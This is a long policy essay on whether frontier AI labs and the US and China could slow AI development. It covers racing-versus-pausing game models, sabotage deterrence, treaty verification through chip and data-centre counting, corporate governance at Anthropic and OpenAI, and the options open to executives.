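An agreement among American companies would not bind the developers of open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and run copies where no one can monitor them.

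The lag between leading closed models and open-weight models gives people who defend computer systems some time to prepare. A pause by the leading companies would not shorten that time for today's capabilities, because open-weight developers would reach the same level at about the same date anyway. But if the pause let those developers catch up, the next dangerous capability could appear in open and closed models together, leaving defenders no warning. A pause would therefore be more useful if companies and governments used it to strengthen the defence of computer systems.

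Open-weight models also put commercial pressure on a company that slows down. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro would have cost about $0.28 at its developer's advertised price. Customers pay the higher price partly because the American models are better, so a company whose models stopped improving could struggle to keep charging it.

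AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lead in the most dangerous skills may therefore be longer than four months.

### When would a state pause out of self-interest?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If a state that raced wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both. Four quantities affect the choice:

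- The **capability gap** is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The **winner's advantage**, between 0 and 1, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. Winning is worth 1.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, *C*, uses the same scale and can be greater than 1.
- **Uncertainty** about what it takes to build superintelligence makes the winner harder to predict.

If two states are evenly matched, the winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is low, then when both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely and an expected value of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent but risks catastrophe, so it expects 0.695 − 0.123*C*, where *C* is the harm from a catastrophe. That is better than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 1.6. If both race, each expects 0.425 − 0.15*C*, while a state that pauses alone expects 0.182 − 0.123*C*.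 Pausing while the other state races is therefore better than racing too once *C* is above about 9.

The thresholds change if one state is clearly ahead, with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice.

| | Both race | Between the thresholds | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | *C* below 1.6 | Both race or both pause | *C* above 9 |
| One state ahead | *C* below 1.4 | The leader pauses and the other races | *C* above 3.6 |

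For evenly matched states, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.6 and a stag hunt when *C* is between 1.6 and 9. A government is in the prisoner's dilemma if it thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as losing control, which puts its *C* near zero, but not if it thinks losing control would be far worse.

Opponents of a slowdown fear that China would race if the United States paused. In the model, when the leader pauses and the other state races, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 per cent, but it still prefers to pause. It would rather have a smaller chance of winning safely than a larger chance of winning with a system it might not control.

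Restraint also becomes easier when winning matters less or the outcome is harder to predict. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 6. If uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.

The model's weakest assumption is that when both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so with perfect safety. That is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, during which neither state would win anything. The model also assumes that riskier racing is faster, which need not be true.

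Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, so a moratorium may soon be in their interest. Their evidence is mostly polls, open letters and official steps from 2023 to 2025, including an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. It is better evidence of growing public worry than of what the American or Chinese president would give up. Two of the paper's authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

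### The "Manhattan Trap"

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without calculating thresholds. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give one state decisive military power, is also a reason not to race. A rival that was about to lose might go to war to prevent that outcome. Haste would make the winner more likely to lose control of its system. Even a winner that kept control would hold so much power that its own democracy might not survive. They call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

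Katzke and Futerman are right about this only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. The danger of war supports their case, since a frightened rival might attack a state that races alone. Their argument is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to bring only ordinary military advantages, but that person also has less reason to race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose that each state threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that comes close to giving that rival dominance over the others. A state might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. They call this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

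The threat of sabotage would lower T, the reward for racing alone, without requiring the two states to trust each other, but it has to be credible. Suppose a state values having its own superintelligence at 10 points and would lose 5 if a rival wrecked the project. The threat deters it only if it thinks sabotage is more than 67 per cent likely to succeed. If it values superintelligence at 100 points, the threshold is 95 per cent. Deterrence therefore needs to be most reliable when people think coming first is decisive, which is the situation the proposal is meant for.

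Sabotage may not be that reliable. The attacker has to find out about the project in time, and might have only weeks if AI has begun to improve itself quickly. Damaging the chips would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or the methods researchers had learned. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide and scatter their data centres, which would make a treaty harder to verify.

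A state that mistook a large but harmless project for a threat might attack a nuclear power, which could be catastrophic. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities. These steps would reduce the danger, but states would still face the most difficult judgement, which is how close a rival project has to come before an attack is justified.

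### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

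On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

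Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. None of these accounts mentions a limit on the speed of development.

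At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. In the two-state model, the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Their public positions are the reverse, with China asking for coordination and the United States resisting rules. But Xi committed China to very little, and a country that is behind would gain from any agreement that slowed the leader more.

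Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Such controls could lengthen the American lead, which would let American companies slow down for longer without falling behind. They also give China a reason to doubt that the United States wants both sides to show restraint. If the US government uses the extra time only to build faster, it will confirm that doubt.

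### What could a treaty verify?

Amodei has ranked possible agreements with China from the easiest to reach to the hardest, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of every model before release, perhaps through a global standards body
3. a "speed limit" on AI that develops its own successors
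4. a large reduction in the overall rate of development, or a pause

He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left both countries able to deter an attack. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls the coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

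The United States and China may find it hardest to verify the agreements they would sign most readily. A ban on dangerous uses of AI would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for years. A limit on the pace of AI development would require inspectors to know how much a company's AI was contributing to its research. A ban on all large training runs would be simpler to police, because any such run would violate it.

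The first treaties to limit nuclear missiles counted launchers, largely because satellites could see them. An AI treaty could count data centres for the same reason. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips use 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 125,000 American homes. A site of that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. A government could still split the work among many smaller sites, though the work would then go more slowly.

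Inspectors could also record chips as they left the factory, since few companies can make the most advanced ones. They would have to account for chips already in use and smuggled ones. They would also need to know who was using each chip, because a developer can rent computing power in another country. The American rules on remote access are meant to prevent this.

A treaty could work even if inspectors didn't find every chip. Suppose one side hid a tenth of its computing power and kept racing while the other paused. Epoch AI doubts that better methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing, so the secret project would probably advance much more slowly than an open one. If inspectors discovered it within a few months, the side that had paused could resume at full speed before losing much ground. Inspectors would have less time to find the project if the two sides were nearly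 level or if a small project could find a much more efficient method.

Inspectors might distinguish some training from ordinary use of a model by how the chips are connected. Pretraining a large model usually requires thousands of chips with very fast connections, while a company can serve customers from much smaller groups of chips. A treaty could therefore limit how chips are connected and still let companies sell their existing models. But reinforcement learning is harder to detect this way because the model spends much of that training producing answers to practice tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers.

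## What can an executive who feels trapped do?

The head of an AI company who says "we have no choice" may mean that slowing down would hurt the company too much, that it would achieve nothing because rivals would carry on, or that the company's legal duties forbid it. The legal claim is the easiest to check, and for most slowdowns it is wrong. The other two depend on facts about rivals, investors and staff, some of which an executive can find out.

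The objection that a delay would hurt the company is separate from the objection that it would be futile, because how much the company loses doesn't determine whether everyone becomes safer. The claim of futility can also conflict with an executive's other beliefs. For example, Amodei says rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. If they watch the company that closely, they probably react to its speed too.

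### Does company law forbid slowing down?

Directors of an American company must serve the company and its shareholders, but judges let them decide how. Under the *business judgment rule*, a court won't second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder complained that the Chicago Cubs baseball team was losing money because its president refused to install lights for night games, which he thought would harm the neighbourhood. The shareholder lost, and the judges did not have to decide whether the president was right.

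Directors of an ordinary company can go too far in putting other goals ahead of shareholder value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, whose founders openly said they were not trying to maximise its value for shareholders. But the head of an AI company could usually defend a delay as good for shareholders, who also lose when a model breaks into other people's computers.

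Directors can also get into legal trouble for too little caution. After contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, a shareholder sued the company's directors, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have even more freedom because both are *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its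 public purpose.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security, according to karnahero's *Famous quotes* (2026), a blog summary of legal research on the two companies.

These rules allow restraint but do little to require it. Only shareholders can sue over how a Delaware public benefit corporation balances its interests, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is reckless can't sue to hold it to its stated purpose. Competition law is a more serious obstacle to restraint, but it applies only when companies slow down together.

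### Who could overrule the executive?

Anthropic's public shareholders can't stop Amodei from slowing down. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that ordinary shareholders will have no voice. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but if shareholders have no voice, an executive can't easily blame them for the company's speed.

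The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, though the directors it elects could. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So Amodei's colleagues are the people most able to block or force a slowdown.

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety. The law professor Jesse Fried doubts that this makes the board independent, because Altman chose its current members and nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on it. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried adds that OpenAI might ask state officials to relax the arrangement if it made selling shares difficult. Altman could still slow down, but these problems make it less likely that anyone else would force him to.

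Hassabis has less freedom because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose leaders can overrule him.

Staff may be harder to overrule than investors. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that structures like OpenAI's can harm both investors and the mission they are meant to protect. According to Fried, the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats, and leading researchers who shared their concerns later left. An executive who tried to stop development overnight might face a similar revolt, but the reaction to a chief executive's dismissal is weak evidence of how staff would react to a delay. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed July's statement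 on pacing.

Cloud contracts are the most concrete pressure. Anthropic has agreed to pay roughly $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of these deals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the agreements with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

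At that rate, six weeks of SpaceXAI's computing costs about $4.3 billion, or 3 per cent of the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June. Anthropic would lose less than that in a six-week delay, because it could still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But if it stopped for years, it would still owe the money while customers left for better models.

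As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote a month later that full self-improvement, with no human involvement, would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". The two statements are compatible, because a company can automate much of its research and still keep people in charge. But a chief executive who has sold shares on that plan will find it harder to announce that the automation has gone far enough.

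LexBlog argues that a leader's conviction matters more than a company's legal form. In February 2026 Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had more elaborate safeguards for its mission, did not visibly resist. One confrontation can't prove this, but it suggests that a leader who wants to accept a loss can sometimes do so.

### The options, from cheapest to costliest

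The table orders the options by how much the company or the executive would usually have to give up. A long delay can be a bigger sacrifice than a short stop, and a phone call requires almost no sacrifice if it stays within competition law.

| Option | Where it helps | What it signals | What would make it empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose internal capabilities | Stag hunt, and a prisoner's dilemma that companies play repeatedly | The company is not hiding a lead | Weak tests, or results that come out months late |
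| Publish a conditional commitment | Stag hunt | It would hold back if others did | No named rivals, dates or judge |
| Telephone the rivals | Stag hunt, or chicken if they can take turns | Its leader wants a deal | Nothing specific to accept or refuse |
| Support binding rules at some cost | Prisoner's dilemma | It would accept limits on itself | Rules that burden only rivals or can't pass |
| Delay one stage of work | Stag hunt | It will risk losing ground | An original date that nobody can check |
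| Stop | Chicken, if the rival is certain to race | Its leaders think the danger is grave | Staff and chips that move straight to a rival |
| Resign | No game directly | The executive's own conviction | Silence, and a successor who changes nothing |

A bigger sacrifice doesn't always make a promise of restraint more convincing, because a company that plans to race may be willing to make the same sacrifice. In the earlier example with two companies, suppose the rival will hold back if it believes the company will too. A company that thinks a lone racer makes catastrophe 9 per cent likely expects −2 from mutual restraint and −10 from a race, so it gains 8 points by convincing the rival. A company that puts the figure at 6 per cent gains 9 points if it convinces the rival and then races, because it expects −1 instead of −10. Either company would accept a delay that lost it 5 points, so the rival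 can't tell from the delay which of them it is dealing with.

Admitting inspectors better distinguishes honest companies from those that plan to race. An honest company gives up only some secrecy, while a company that plans to race also loses the 9 points, because the inspectors would catch it. Disclosure can therefore be one of the least burdensome options for an honest company and among the most informative for its rivals.

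A conditional commitment requires no sacrifice until rivals accept it, which is also its weakness. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. A company could answer this objection by naming the few rivals that matter and promising to hold back for a fixed period once they agree, even if others don't.

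Support for binding rules is most informative when the company is ahead and the law has a real chance of passing. An executive could give up more in support of a proposed rule by obeying it before it becomes law. Anthropic has partly done this by waiting 14 days, though it wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Leaders could also back a stronger measure that binds everyone. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei should sign, because all three have said that they would slow down if they could or that they wish they had more time. It proposes that their employees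 press them to sign. But a leader could want more time without wanting a ban, so refusing to sign would not prove insincerity.

Stopping reduces the danger only if the work doesn't continue elsewhere. If researchers take the company's methods to a rival, and cloud providers rent that rival the chips the company gave up, the race may barely slow. A company could limit this transfer by keeping its staff and chips and using both for safety work for as long as its money lasted.

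Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover this or why he would then keep his word. The promise would mean more if Anthropic said in advance which test results would trigger it and let someone outside the company judge them.

A chief executive who resigns attracts attention but gives up control of what happens next. The board chooses the successor, who may care less about safety, and rivals may respond by speeding up. Resigning makes more sense when the board has already rejected a slowdown, because the executive then has less influence to lose and can tell the public what happened.

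### Why don't the leaders simply agree?

Katja Grace's *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) asks what is so difficult about agreeing to pause. Grace notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all call AI a huge danger, yet are apparently giving in to an arms race. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. If the four decided together that they wanted to pause, she thinks they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the agreement. She asks whether none of them has the phone number of China's leader, or anything he wants. She doesn't think they are "bringing their A game to this".

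The contracts in Anthropic's prospectus support her view. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic and SpaceXAI made or amended computing agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, although they sell competing models. If their leaders can agree on contracts that large, they can at least talk to each other about safety.

One reply is that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei might lose much of their power if they stopped, because they attract money and talent partly through their companies' continued progress. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 shows that employees can decide who runs a company. This reply is now somewhat weaker for Amodei, because Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters and he has already delayed a model without losing his job. It is stronger for Hassabis, whose employer could replace him.

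A more damaging reply is that some leaders don't want to pause. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters, and presumes the answer is no. If he is right, the answer to Grace's question in Amodei's case is that he doesn't want a pause, rather than that coordinating one is difficult. Other leaders may prefer a gamble for first place to a secure share of the future, even with a small chance of destroying everything.

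Musk and Altman also have reasons to distrust each other. Musk helped found OpenAI, fell out with Altman and sued the company. A federal jury ruled against him in May 2026. An earlier deal between the two men also went badly. A written agreement with outside inspectors could help, but each man would first have to believe the other wanted it to work.

Grace also leaves out Zuckerberg and any investor who might fund a new competitor. Four leaders could slow down work on frontier models but not necessarily the companies trying to catch up, so their agreement would need either a time limit or laws that bound everyone else.

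These replies are reasons an agreement might fail, but they aren't evidence that anyone has tried to reach one. Since Grace wrote in April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have held talks, but these seem to have been about safety rather than the pace of development. None of the leaders seems to have publicly offered a rival a specific slowdown and been refused, so the claim that rivals would never agree is still a prediction.

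### Is it right to take part?

Amodei's answer is to stay at the frontier and influence it. In his first essay on pacing, he writes that not building AI would either deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. His "race to the top" also depends on recruits. Amodei asks recruits who accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this.

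To justify taking part, Amodei would have to show that these copied practices reduce the danger by more than Anthropic's presence in the race increases it. His evidence is mainly his own account of recruiting. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for being first but not the case for taking part.

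Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes his charge that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", which he called a "hubristic gamble". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

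Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But he feared that growing pressure would make the company cut corners, and he warned against using exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. According to The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American companies more achievable, though preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

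A person who refuses because they think it is wrong to help impose such a risk on others needs to show only that the risk is real and that their work adds to it. A person who leaves to make the world safer also has to show that leaving achieves more than staying. Anthropic can presumably replace one researcher, so Coxon's effect came mostly from the more than 100 million views his posts received. Nobody has shown that he influenced Amodei, who published his call to slow down four days after the resignation, but also after the employees' statement and the summer's break-ins. A chief executive would be harder to replace and would draw even more attention, but would also give up far more power to change the company from inside.

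People who compete because progress is worth it can point to the cost of delay. Amodei, who doesn't hold this view in full, writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay would cost 10 million lives that earlier treatments would have saved, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay then saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one eighth of a percentage point. (Counting future generations would make the threshold lower still.)

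Someone who holds this view would therefore have to show that waiting does almost nothing for safety, or that the benefits of speed are much larger than in this example. They would also have to explain why a few companies should be allowed to take the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

### Questions that would test the trap

An executive could answer most of these privately, without slowing down first.

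1. Would the company hold back if every serious rival agreed to and inspectors could confirm it? If not, competition is not the main reason it is racing.
2. How much would a delay of six weeks, six months or two years cost in cash, customers and staff? A company may survive one of these and not another, and "too costly" means little without a length and a figure.
3. Which rival would overtake it, and how does the executive know that this rival would not slow down too? A guess from the rival's public behaviour is much weaker evidence than a refused offer.
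4. What would the company do with the time, and would that make anyone safer if rivals carried on? If the answer is nothing, a unilateral slowdown really may be futile, though a joint one might not be.
5. Who could overrule the decision, and have they said they would? An executive who has never asked the board for a delay doesn't yet know whether it would refuse.
6. What evidence would persuade the company to stop, and who outside it would judge that evidence? If no result would be enough, the company's choice to race does not depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be.
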